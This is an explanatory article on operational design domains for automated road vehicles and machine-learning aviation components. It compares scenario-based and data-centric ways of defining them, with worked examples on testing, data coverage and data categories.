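# Scenario-Based and Data-Centric Definitions of the Operational Design Domain

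## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. For a driverless shuttle, the ODD might be a fixed route in daylight at low speed. For software that assists a pilot during take-off, it might be a range of altitudes and airspeeds. Developers use the ODD to decide what to build and test. In service, the automation has to stop or hand over control at the limits of its ODD. The concept comes from road vehicles, and engineers in aviation, rail and shipping have since adopted it. Aviation engineers also changed what the term refers to, so "ODD" can mean the domain of a whole vehicle in one document and that of a single software component in another.

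### The road-vehicle definition

The usual starting point for defining an operational design domain (ODD) is *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). *J3016* defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and can require that certain traffic or road features be present or absent.

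One of SAE International's examples is an automated vehicle that may operate only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. At noon on the base, at 20 mph, the vehicle is inside its ODD. If it leaves the base, it is outside its ODD, even if the light and its speed have not changed. Because the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion, SAE holds that a feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables go into it.

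The boundary of an ODD is not always sharp. Another SAE example is a Level 3 highway feature, which does all the driving while a person stands ready to take over. Its ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the feature can continue by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, without necessarily leaving its ODD. If they stay faded for longer, the feature asks the person to take over.

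A level of automation therefore means little without the system's ODD. For decades, airport shuttles have run at Level 4, with no human fallback, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather has a lower automation level but is much harder to build. Of Levels 1 to 5, only Level 5 has no ODD limits. The limits at the other levels usually reflect what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons.

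### The operational domain in aviation

Aircraft engineers have long specified operating conditions under other names. The best-known example is the flight envelope, the range of combinations of altitude and airspeed (often given as a Mach number) at which an aircraft must work properly.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of specification an operational domain (OD). The OD covers all foreseeable conditions under which the finished product has to fulfil its missions. Each of its parameters has a range of admissible values and, where it matters, a record of how often those values occur. Some parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or dust. Others describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude or roll angle. A third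 group covers the aircraft's health, such as whether the system must still work with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

Listing a range for each parameter is seldom enough, because the limits of one parameter can depend on the value of another. Kaakai and colleagues draw their example envelope of speed and altitude as an irregular hexagon, whereas a rectangle would allow every listed speed at every listed altitude. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car, whose tightest possible turn depends on its speed.

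The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, uses the same two terms. According to EASA's *Concept Paper*, its guidance for machine-learning applications, aviation developers already record operating conditions, but less formally than AI-based systems require. EASA therefore defines an OD for the AI-based system and a separate, more detailed ODD for the component that contains the machine learning. It adapted the wording of its ODD definition from SAE's, which makes it easy to miss that the two definitions cover different things. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that what road engineers call the ODD of a system corresponds to aviation's OD, while aviation's ODD belongs one or more layers further down.

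### From the aircraft to the model

Those layers come from ordinary systems engineering, in which a team divides a product into parts and gives each part its own requirements. An AI-based system contains several subsystems, at least one of which uses machine learning. That subsystem contains an ML constituent (EASA writes "AI/ML constituent"), which consists of one or more trained models and the hardware and software that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. The hardware and software might, for example, clean or rescale an input, or blend the results of two models. The ML model is the trained function that turns inputs into outputs.

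As the requirements pass down through the layers, so does the domain. Kaakai and colleagues call the result an allocation, and they work through one for a function used during take-off:

| Layer | Share of the domain in the take-off example |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | The whole flight envelope, all phases of flight (the OD) |
| ML-based subsystem | The take-off region at the bottom of the envelope |
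| ML constituent | Mach 0 to 0.4, altitude −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| ML model | Mach 0 to 0.4, altitude 0 to 15,000 ft |

The last two rows differ because, in the example, there are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train a model. The engineers therefore narrowed the model's ODD but left the constituent's unchanged. An aircraft taking off from 1,000 ft below sea level is then inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's. Other parts of the constituent must handle this case, for example a filter that keeps the input away from the model and a switch to an alternative function.

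A share can also equal or exceed the domain it came from. A team may design a model for a wider range than the aircraft will use, so that the model remains robust near the limits.

### What changes when a component learns

In conventional software, an engineer writes a requirement, a programmer writes code to meet it, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. An ML model is instead a function with adjustable parameters, often very many, which an algorithm sets during training, so it has no code that a reviewer can trace to a requirement in this way. In supervised learning, the focus of EASA's guidance, each training example pairs an input with the correct output, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the model's outputs closer to the correct ones. The model's behaviour is therefore inferred from the examples. If they include no take-offs in heavy rain, no one has specified, even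 indirectly, what the model should do in heavy rain.

The description of the domain still states where the component must work, but it must therefore also guide which data the developers collect and use for training and testing. Kaakai and colleagues regard collecting a data set based on the described domain as the major change from conventional practice, which already included specifying a domain. In EASA's guidance, the ODD is likewise the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data, and later for monitoring the data received in operation.

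This makes the ODD of a learned component more detailed than an ordinary list of limits. Werner and colleagues write it as a table that gives each parameter's range, its distribution and, where possible, the sensor that produces the data. Some rows describe things that the model never receives as a separate input. For example, a model that processes camera images receives only pixels, not a separate measurement of fog. If the aircraft will fly in fog, the ODD must still include it, because someone has to make sure that the data set contains foggy images.

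Developers fit a model's parameters with *training data* and measure the trained model's performance with *test data*, which they keep out of training. A *distribution* describes how often each value, or each combination of values, occurs. A model *generalises* if it performs well on data that were not used in its development. Werner and colleagues stress that any estimate of generalisation is a statement of probability, valid only if the data in operation follow the same distribution as the data used in development. An *out-of-distribution* input comes from a different distribution, perhaps because it was recorded in another season or with different equipment. Such an input may still lie inside the ODD. For example, an ODD can permit rain even if nearly all the training data were recorded in dry conditions. In aviation, *learning assurance* is the planned work of showing that a model and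 its data meet their requirements.

### Completeness and representativeness

Two properties of a data set matter most for an ODD. A data set is *complete* if it covers every relevant combination of conditions in the domain, and *representative* if those conditions occur in it as often as they do in the intended operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a toy example to show why testers need both.

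A developer has promised a customer that an image classifier will correctly tell dogs from cats in 90% of cases in Germany. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each choose 1,000 photographs and score them without mistakes.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions (about 3 dogs to 4 cats) | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

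The classifier is the same in every row, but the first tester would report that it does comfortably better than promised, and the second would report that it does worse. Neither test set is representative, although both are complete if species is the only condition that matters, since each contains many dogs and cats.

The testers can still correct their results because each measured the two species separately. Weighting the figures by the true proportions, 3/7 of 85% for dogs plus 4/7 of 95% for cats, gives 90.7%. Weighting cannot fill a gap in the data, however. A tester who had photographed only cats would report 95% and have no figure for dogs to include.

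Gaps are easier to overlook when a domain has more conditions. Suppose the domain also distinguishes day from night. A test set of dogs by day and cats by night contains every listed value but only two of the four combinations. Representative sampling does not guarantee completeness either. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a hairless cat, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Missing a rare condition hardly matters for a pet classifier, but in a safety-critical system that condition may be dangerous.

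EASA defines representativeness in much the same way, as a similarity between the distribution of a data set's key characteristics and that of the inputs in the intended application. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read the agency's guidance on completeness as requiring proof that no critical gaps exist inside the boundaries of the constituent's ODD. Engineers also apply the term "completeness" to the description itself. Werner and colleagues count an operational domain as complete only if it omits no safety-relevant attribute. A data set may cover every combination of the listed conditions even if the description omits one that matters.

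### Two ways to define the domain

In a *scenario-based* definition, engineers express the ODD as operating conditions and derive test scenarios from them. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and the system at one moment, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. For example, engineers can turn rain at night into a scenario type by setting the time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the precipitation above zero. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car-industry standards body, explains that the kinds of scenario a vehicle may meet depend on its ODD. A low-speed shuttle on set urban routes will meet pedestrians and cyclists, so it needs different tests from an automated motorway feature limited to dry, divided roads. To keep ODD descriptions consistent, the industry uses standard taxonomies of operating conditions, such as the one in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*.

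In a *data-centric* definition, engineers express the ODD as parameter ranges and distributions, then classify the data the component can encounter in operation by where they fall relative to the region these define. A data point may lie well inside the region, on its boundary or outside it. It may also lie inside only because of a processing error or a parameter missing from the description. For each category, the engineers consider how the data could affect the model and the layers above it, and which requirements or safeguards should follow.

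Fateh Kaakai (Thales), Sridhar Adibhatla (Rockdale Systems), Ganesh Pai (KBR, at NASA's Ames Research Center) and Emmanuelle Escorihuela (Airbus) named this contrast in 2023, describing road-vehicle practice as scenario-based and their own approach as data-centric. Their paper grew out of a joint effort by two standards committees, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, to write a certification process for aviation products that use AI. They presented their approach as a new characterisation, separate from the automotive one, and left a detailed comparison with the ODD concepts of the car industry and other safety-critical sectors to future work.

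## Defining the domain by operating conditions and scenarios

Road engineers begin with a shared list of operating conditions. They mark which of these the vehicle must handle, write scenarios that fit the marked conditions, and choose some as tests. For example, the developer of a motorway feature that does all the driving at up to 110 km/h might want to know whether it copes when another car cuts in, moving from the next lane into the gap ahead.

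### A shared list of conditions

Engineers call such a list a taxonomy. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. Each group is divided further. For example, a motorway is a type of drivable area, which is part of the scenery.

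The British Standards Institution (BSI) published this taxonomy as PAS 1883. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, which appeared in 2023 and uses the same three groups. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO 34503 and dropped the superseded content.

Many of the entries have units, so two people can agree on whether a condition holds. Khastgir's optional rain classes run from light (under 2.5 mm/h) through moderate (up to 7.6 mm/h) and heavy (up to 50 mm/h) to cloudbursts above 100 mm/h. Developers must also state the period and area over which they average rainfall. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may meet a burst far heavier than the average for its area. Snowfall is harder to measure, and Khastgir grades it by how far a person can see, from more than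 1 km in light snow to less than 0.5 km in heavy snow. Visibility to a person is a poor guide for radar, which works at different wavelengths from the human eye.

### Limits, and limits that depend on each other

The developer now goes through the taxonomy and sets a limit for each relevant entry. For the motorway feature, the result might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with at least two lanes each way, each at least 3.5 m wide |
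| Rain | None, light or moderate (up to 7.6 mm/h) |
| Snow | None |
| Light | Day or night |
| Traffic | Cars, lorries and motorcycles |
| Vehicle's own speed | Up to 110 km/h in the dry, up to 80 km/h in rain |

A real ODD can be short. Khastgir reproduces one from a trial of the Capri project in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allowed the vehicle to use space shared with pedestrians, in wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snow.

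In the last row of the table, the permitted speed depends on the rain. Checklists tend to omit such dependencies. Khastgir writes one sample ODD both as a checklist and as sentences. The checklist has a "yes" beside motorways, but the sentences rule out motorways in rainfall, so anyone who read only the checklist would think that the vehicle could use a motorway in the rain. *Road Vehicles* therefore requires developers to define how conditions depend on each other, and gives the example of a vehicle limited to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

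Under the same standard, a developer who permits a general condition also permits everything beneath it in the taxonomy. An ODD that simply allows "rainfall" therefore includes cloudbursts, so the ODD for a vehicle that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit of 2.5 mm/h.

Developers also have to decide whether the ODD includes conditions they have not listed. In its concept paper for OpenODD, a format for ODDs, ASAM distinguishes a restrictive mode, which excludes unlisted conditions, from a permissive mode, which includes them. ASAM suggests the restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole, because developers are unlikely to have designed a vehicle for a condition they did not foresee.

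ASAM also wants every situation to be classified as either inside or outside the ODD, but developers can allow for brief disturbances. For example, under *Road Vehicles*, a manufacturer could permit heavy rain for up to two minutes, and a similar time limit would suit lane lines that fade briefly.

### Writing the domain for a computer

If the ODD is in a form that software can process, a program can check whether a scenario lies inside it or whether two of its rules contradict each other. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the taxonomy of ISO 34503 in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. Two of their limits, slightly abridged, look like this:

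```
const speed_limit_global = 30.0

lane_dimension: Float(isBetween(2.7, 3.2))
speed_limit: Float(isBetween(0, speed_limit_global))
```

The code accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m and speed limits from 0 to 30. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31, Pkl did not produce the ODD and reported which rule the value had broken. Some entries, such as which side of the road traffic drives on, have no default, so a developer must set them.

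Skoglund and colleagues judged that their version only partly met their criteria for readability and traceability. Pkl can export an ODD that a separate tool then draws as a tree, which helps reviewers. However, the code is not linked directly to the taxonomy, so someone must check by hand that each parameter still matches its definition in the standard. Pkl also does not record who changed a limit or why, so developers have to track this with other software.

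ASAM's format has since become a standard. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April of that year, and developers can use it to write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in the common data format YAML, or in the language that ASAM created for scenarios. The speed rule of the motorway feature would look roughly like this in one of the notations from the concept paper, where the arrow means "implies":

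```
keep(speed in [0..110]kph)
keep(weather.rain != none => speed in [0..80]kph)
```

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen's commercial-vehicle brand has presented its work with OpenODD for the ID Buzz, a Level 4 self-driving van being tested in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin.

A common format makes it possible to compare the conditions a vehicle can handle with those in a particular place. In an example from ASAM, a city expects cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic, none of which the vehicle can handle, so it must not drive itself there. Traffic in the city also moves at up to 60 km/h, whereas the vehicle reaches only 50 km/h. This difference alone does not rule out the city, because the vehicle has to cope with faster traffic but does not have to match its speed. A program that only compared the two numbers would wrongly report a conflict.

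These checks can show that an ODD is consistent, but the developer needs tests to show that its limits are right. Pkl will accept a speed limit of 30 whether or not the vehicle can drive safely at that speed.

### From a sentence to one test

The ODD in the table permits other cars but does not state what they do. To obtain a scenario under *Road Vehicles*, the developer takes one part of the ODD and adds the behaviour of the other road users, the events that set it off, and the behaviour expected of the automated vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, express this step as a formula:

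S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is a behaviour the vehicle must be capable of, such as responding to a cut-in, and ω is one choice of values for the conditions in the ODD. The symbol ⊗ means the vehicle must perform b under the conditions ω. Shinde and colleagues at the self-driving company Torc list 21 such behaviours for motorways, cities and freight hubs. Each pairing of a behaviour with a set of conditions gives a family of scenarios.

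Engineers write scenarios at several levels of detail. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that the most common classes in earlier reviews were functional, logical and concrete scenarios. ISO 34503 adds an abstract level after the functional one, where the description becomes formal.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words. For example, on a motorway in rain, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, and a concrete scenario has a single value for each parameter.

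| Parameter | Logical scenario | Where the range comes from | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's own speed | 60–80 km/h | ODD (upper limit in rain) | 80 km/h |
| Rain | Above 0, up to 7.6 mm/h | ODD | 5 mm/h |
| Light | Day or night | ODD | Night |
| Road friction | 0.5–0.8 | Measurements on wet roads | 0.6 |
| Other car's speed | 40–80 km/h | Recorded traffic | 60 km/h |
| Gap when the car enters the lane | 5–60 m | Recorded traffic | 8.3 m |

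In the concrete scenario, the automated vehicle approaches the other car at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. If neither changed speed, they would collide after 1.5 seconds. Shinde and colleagues use the same time to collision and friction for a car that cuts in at night in the rain.

The developer can work out in advance what the vehicle must do to pass the test. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, it can brake at no more than about 5.9 m/s². At that rate, it uses up 2.6 m of the gap before it has slowed to the other car's speed. This leaves 5.7 m, or about one second, to detect the car and start braking. A vehicle that needs 1.2 seconds will hit the other car even if it then brakes as hard as the road allows.

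Pass criteria can go beyond avoiding a collision. For a lane change, Shinde and colleagues also limit sideways acceleration, and the vehicle must settle near the centre of its lane within three seconds. They require larger safety margins at night and in rain, and give a 20% increase only as an example.

Finally, the developer writes the concrete scenario as a file that a simulator can run. In OpenSCENARIO, a format from ASAM, an event starts when its trigger condition becomes true and then causes an action. For the cut-in, the trigger could be the gap shrinking to a set distance, and the action would be the other car's lane change. A separate file describes the road.

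### Choosing which tests to run

The cut-in above lies inside the ODD, but *Road Vehicles* also calls for tests at the ODD's edge and beyond it. In one test, the rain could increase from 5 to 10 mm/h while the other car is changing lanes, so that the vehicle leaves its ODD at a difficult moment. In another, someone could try to switch the feature on in snow, and it should not activate.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish scenarios drawn from expert knowledge, such as traffic rules, from those drawn from data, such as recorded driving and accident reports. Since 2023, researchers have also increasingly used generative AI to write scenarios. A language model can turn a sentence into a runnable test, though Zhou and colleagues warn that it may produce movements that no real vehicle could make. All the reviews they examined described validating scenarios as a major challenge, because the field lacks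 standard measures of scenario quality.

Several organisations collect scenarios in databases. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a European effort to let developers search many of these databases at once for scenarios that match an ODD. The developer then assigns each scenario to a simulator, a test track or a public road. Simulation is fast and safe, but physical tests must confirm that its results are realistic. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend including ordinary scenarios as well as difficult ones, because extreme cases alone give little idea of how the vehicle performs across its ODD.

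### Micro-ODDs

A large ODD creates a problem for safety rules that have to hold everywhere in it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, illustrate this with the distance that a vehicle should keep from the one ahead. They start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of equations published by the company Mobileye, in which the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

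or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the vehicle's own speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time. During the response time, the vehicle may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at up to B.

In the example by Koopman and colleagues, both vehicles travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g. If the following vehicle can brake at 0.7 g and the one ahead at 1 g, the formula gives a minimum gap of 32 m. If ice reduces the following vehicle's braking to 0.1 g, the gap grows to 338 m. A single rule for the whole ODD would have to assume ice and require the longer gap even in summer, which other drivers would not tolerate.

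Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits and its own safe distance. One might cover dry, flat roads and another icy hills. Developers can link each micro-ODD to a validation test that reproduces the worst case within its limits. A micro-ODD can also include expected obstacles, planned manoeuvres and known faults, such as weakened brakes.

According to Koopman and colleagues, splitting a micro-ODD is worthwhile only if it allows a substantially shorter distance in a common situation and the vehicle can tell the two parts apart. A road with patches of ice may look the same as a wet one, so the vehicle should switch to the cautious micro-ODD when the temperature is near freezing and rain has recently fallen, even if it has not detected any ice.

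Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs lets engineers prove that a distance is safe within each one, but they can only estimate the probability that the vehicle has selected the correct one. The proofs also assume certain behavior from other drivers. Koopman and colleagues list cut-ins among the events that can violate these assumptions, because a car suddenly appears at less than the safe distance. Each micro-ODD where cut-ins can occur therefore still needs its own cut-in test.

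In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) applied the idea to a shunting locomotive in a simulation of Munich's northern rail yard. They restricted the domain to a single movement from one track to another, under a clear sky between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route wherever the track layout became more complex, which gave four scenarios.

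Schäfer and Cichon used cubes to represent obstacles instead of listing possible ones, such as people, animals or lost cargo. The smallest cube had edges of 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, and the largest had edges of 3 m, roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon. They ran each of eight scenario variations once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 test runs.

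The runs exposed four faults in the locomotive's open-source software:

- It recognised small cubes but became unreliable at about 2 m and missed larger ones.
- Its map was so coarse that, on curves, it mistook an obstacle on the neighbouring track for one on its own, and stopped.
- It detected a signal correctly but reported the wrong setting in a status message.
- With no obstacle ahead, it drove past its destination, because no one had programmed it to stop there.

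A developer who had tested only a few small obstacles would have missed the first fault, and missing an object the size of a wagon is dangerous. But the experiment covered a very small domain and does not show how many micro-ODDs a whole rail yard would need. Cubes suit this locomotive because its software checks only whether something is in the way. A car often has to know what the object is, since a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a post, may step into the road.

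### Strengths of the method

One of the best arguments for scenarios is that they test the whole vehicle, as the rail experiment illustrates. Only the first of the four faults was in obstacle detection. The other three came from the map, the status messages and a missing function, so testing the obstacle detector alone would have missed them.

Scenarios also capture how a situation develops. In the cut-in, each moment may be ordinary on its own, with the other car first in the next lane, then on the lane line, then ahead. The danger comes from the closing speed and how quickly the vehicle responds. That response also affects what happens next, since braking early leaves a larger gap. Separate images cannot reproduce this, even if they show every stage of the manoeuvre.

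Because a scenario can end in a crash, engineers can connect it to a specific harm. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to estimate a vehicle's overall risk. For each scenario in the ODD, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then add up the results. A cut-in with 1.5 seconds to collision may be rare but often lead to a crash, while a gentler one is common and almost always harmless. The calculation puts both on the same scale, which makes the result easier to explain to politicians and the public. The estimate depends on good records of how often each scenario occurs.

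People outside engineering can also read this kind of ODD. A city council can understand "no motorways in rain" and object to it. Large ODDs are harder to read, and Skoglund and colleagues include a diagram of a complete one mainly to show its size and complexity. Even so, a council can look up the few conditions that concern it.

### The endless number of scenarios

The main objection is that no one can list every scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number that a vehicle may meet "virtually infinite", even before counting variations in weather and light. For the cut-in alone, testing ten values for each of its five numerical parameters, by day and by night, would require 200,000 concrete scenarios, and could still miss a dangerous combination between the chosen values.

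Defenders of the method reply that testers do not need every scenario. Wiesbrock agrees that a complete list is impossible and asks instead that the tests cover all the essential scenarios within the ODD. This is ambitious, but conventional testers face the same demand and have developed methods for meeting it. Since the ODD has stated limits, testers can sample within them, add more tests near the edges, and report which regions they left out. They can then try to measure how much of the ODD a given sample covers.

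The reply is sound for the conditions that the ODD limits, but a scenario also has other parameters. In the cut-in, the ODD set the ranges for speed, rain and light, while the other car's speed and the gap came from recorded traffic. A developer can exclude snow from an ODD but not a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard. Under ISO 34503, developers choose behaviours from a separate library, and the ODD does not guarantee that this library is complete. Shinde and colleagues present their list of 21 behaviours as an illustration and do not claim that it is comprehensive.

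The conditions may also be incomplete. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive, so developers can call an ODD complete only in relation to the taxonomy they used. Schäfer and Cichon add that the step from a taxonomy to specific tests is still unstructured, which means two teams could derive quite different tests from the same ODD. Dividing an ODD into smaller domains makes that step easier, but someone still has to decide where to divide it.

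### Is "scenario-based" the right name?

The aviation engineers who contrasted the two approaches in 2023 called the road approach scenario-based, which is a slightly misleading description of how road engineers define an ODD. *Road Vehicles* calls ODDs and scenarios "two distinct but related constructs", and its taxonomy consists of conditions. According to ASAM, part of an ODD becomes a scenario once someone adds the behaviour of the road users, and a scenario can also exist without any ODD.

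Developers should include a test scenario in which someone tries to switch on the motorway feature in snow, even though snow is outside the ODD. If the test scenarios defined the ODD, adding this one would extend the ODD to snow.

Some researchers separate operating conditions from scenarios less strictly. Op den Camp and de Gelder write that scenarios can serve to describe an ODD. A developer could point to a collection of scenarios and promise that the vehicle handles all of them, but such a description would have no clear boundary. The developer would have to judge whether a new situation was similar enough to one in the collection, whereas a rainfall limit of 7.6 mm/h can be checked with a rain gauge. The micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues also combine the two, since they can include expected events and planned manoeuvres as well as conditions.

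In the published standards, road engineers define an ODD by its operating conditions, and "scenario-based" describes how they develop and test the vehicle. The road and aviation definitions are therefore more alike than their names suggest, since both specify parameters, permitted values and dependencies. They differ more in how engineers use them.

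## Defining the domain by categories of data

Road engineers test a cut-in by following the situation as it unfolds. Kaakai and colleagues instead work with single data points, such as one reading of an aircraft's speed and altitude, and sort them by where they lie relative to the ODD. The sorting matters because a trained model produces an output for almost any numbers it receives. A take-off model trained without examples from below sea level will still produce an output there, and a wrong output may look as ordinary as a correct one.

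### Drawing the boundary

Engineers must describe an ODD before they can sort data relative to it, so the method begins with a list of parameters, much as road engineers begin with a taxonomy. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish environmental parameters for conditions outside the aircraft, operational parameters for its own state, and system-health parameters for wear and failures. Besides the weather, the environmental parameters can include the brightness, contrast and blur that affect a camera.

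Developers can easily overlook system health when collecting data. They might record take-offs at every permitted speed and altitude, but if every sensor worked on all of those flights, the data set contains no examples of a failed sensor.

In the take-off example, the constituent's ranges of Mach 0 to 0.4 and −1,300 to 15,000 ft would form a rectangle on a graph, but Kaakai and colleagues draw a pentagon. The missing corner is at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft. An aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on a runway, and no runway is that high. (The highest civil airport, Daocheng Yading in China, is at about 14,500 ft.)

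### The six categories

Once the boundary is set, engineers can sort the data into six categories, one of which has two types. The examples in this table refer to the ML model's ODD, which starts at sea level.

| Category | Where the data lie | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from the boundary | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
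| Corner case (feasible) | At a corner of the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Corner case (infeasible) | At a combination of limits that the ODD excludes | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD, but only because of a processing error | The same outlier, entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD, but only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

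An infeasible corner case is a special kind of outlier. Kaakai and colleagues also use "anomaly" as a collective term for outliers, inliers and novelty data.

A program can recognise outliers by comparing their values with the boundary, but it cannot recognise inliers this way because their values look normal. EASA gives the example of a Fahrenheit temperature recorded as Celsius. A reading of 30 °F, just below freezing, would become 30 °C, a warm day, and both temperatures are plausible.

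The harm an inlier does depends on when the error occurs. If it occurs while developers are preparing training data, the model may learn to respond at 2,000 ft in a way that suits 20,000 ft, which is the effect Kaakai and colleagues describe. If it occurs in flight at 20,000 ft, the model receives an altitude of 2,000 ft and responds as if the aircraft had just taken off.

Novelty data are even harder to recognise, since the values are correct and lie inside the ODD. Engineers would have excluded them if they had listed another parameter, such as air temperature. A missing parameter can also lead engineers to treat data as outliers when they should be nominal. For example, a limit of Mach 0.4 might be right for light aircraft but too low for heavy ones. If the ODD does not include weight, a normal take-off by a heavy aircraft looks like an outlier.

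EASA adopted these category names in its guidance and added singular points, where a mathematical function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The compass bearing to a radio beacon, for instance, has no value directly above the beacon. EASA also says that developers should remove inliers, and detect and manage novelty data and outliers. They should identify edge and corner cases so that they can check that the model is stable, meaning that a tiny change in the input does not cause a large change in the output.

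### Which layer should process the data

The categories describe where data lie, but engineers also need to know whether the developers have already used the data and which part of the system should process them. Kaakai and colleagues define six sets for this purpose.

| Set | Contents | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| InS (in-sample) | Data from development that the model will also process in operation | A recorded take-off whose readings occur again |
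| OutS (out-of-sample) | Data that the model will process in operation but that developers did not use | A new take-off within the model's ODD |
| InMOD | Everything the model should process | Either of the above |
| OutMOD | Data that the constituent should handle without the model | A take-off from 1,000 ft below sea level |
| InCOD | Everything the constituent should process | Any of the above |
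| OutCOD | Data that the constituent should not process | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |

The sets are related as follows, where ∪ joins two sets, ∩ gives their overlap and ∅ is the empty set:

```
InMOD = InS ∪ OutS         InS ∩ OutS = ∅
InCOD = InMOD ∪ OutMOD     InMOD ∩ OutMOD = ∅
                           InCOD ∩ OutCOD = ∅
```

Each data point therefore belongs to exactly one of InS, OutS, OutMOD and OutCOD. The name OutMOD is slightly misleading, because the set contains only data outside the model's ODD but inside the constituent's. If it contained everything outside the model's ODD, then by the second line InCOD would include all possible data and OutCOD would be empty.

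"In-sample" is also broader here than in ordinary statistics, where it usually excludes test data. Kaakai and colleagues count test data as in-sample, and EASA's definition likewise covers all data from development. The model must perform well on the test data, and its developers must justify expecting similar performance on nominal out-of-sample data, which they have never seen. The model must also meet its requirements on edge cases and feasible corner cases.

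A final relation describes RDO, the real data that arrive in operation:

```
RDO ⊇ (InCOD \ InL) ∪ OutCOD
```

InL stands for the inliers, the backslash removes them from InCOD, and ⊇ means that RDO contains at least everything on the right. The relation implies that some data from outside the ODD will arrive, so engineers have to plan for them. Taken literally, it also counts a stationary aircraft at 15,000 ft among the data met in operation, but Kaakai and colleagues chose that example because no one could reasonably expect to encounter it.

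### How one point changes category

A data point's category depends on the ODD it is compared with, and the take-off example has several ODDs. The model's ODD stops at sea level, while the constituent's extends below it. Kaakai and colleagues also suppose that heavy cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the engineers meant to include cargo aircraft, they missed a requirement, and the constituent will operate at speeds of up to Mach 0.5. The wider region that includes these speeds is its "as-operated" ODD.

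| Speed and altitude | Model's ODD | Constituent's ODD, as specified | Constituent's ODD, as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.45, 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Nominal |
| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Corner case |
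| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The point in the second row, Mach 0.4 at sea level, falls into three different categories. For the model, it is a corner case because it combines the highest speed with the lowest altitude. For the constituent, which must also work at lower altitudes, only the speed is at its limit, so the point is an edge case. Once the speed limit rises to Mach 0.5, neither value is extreme and the point is nominal.

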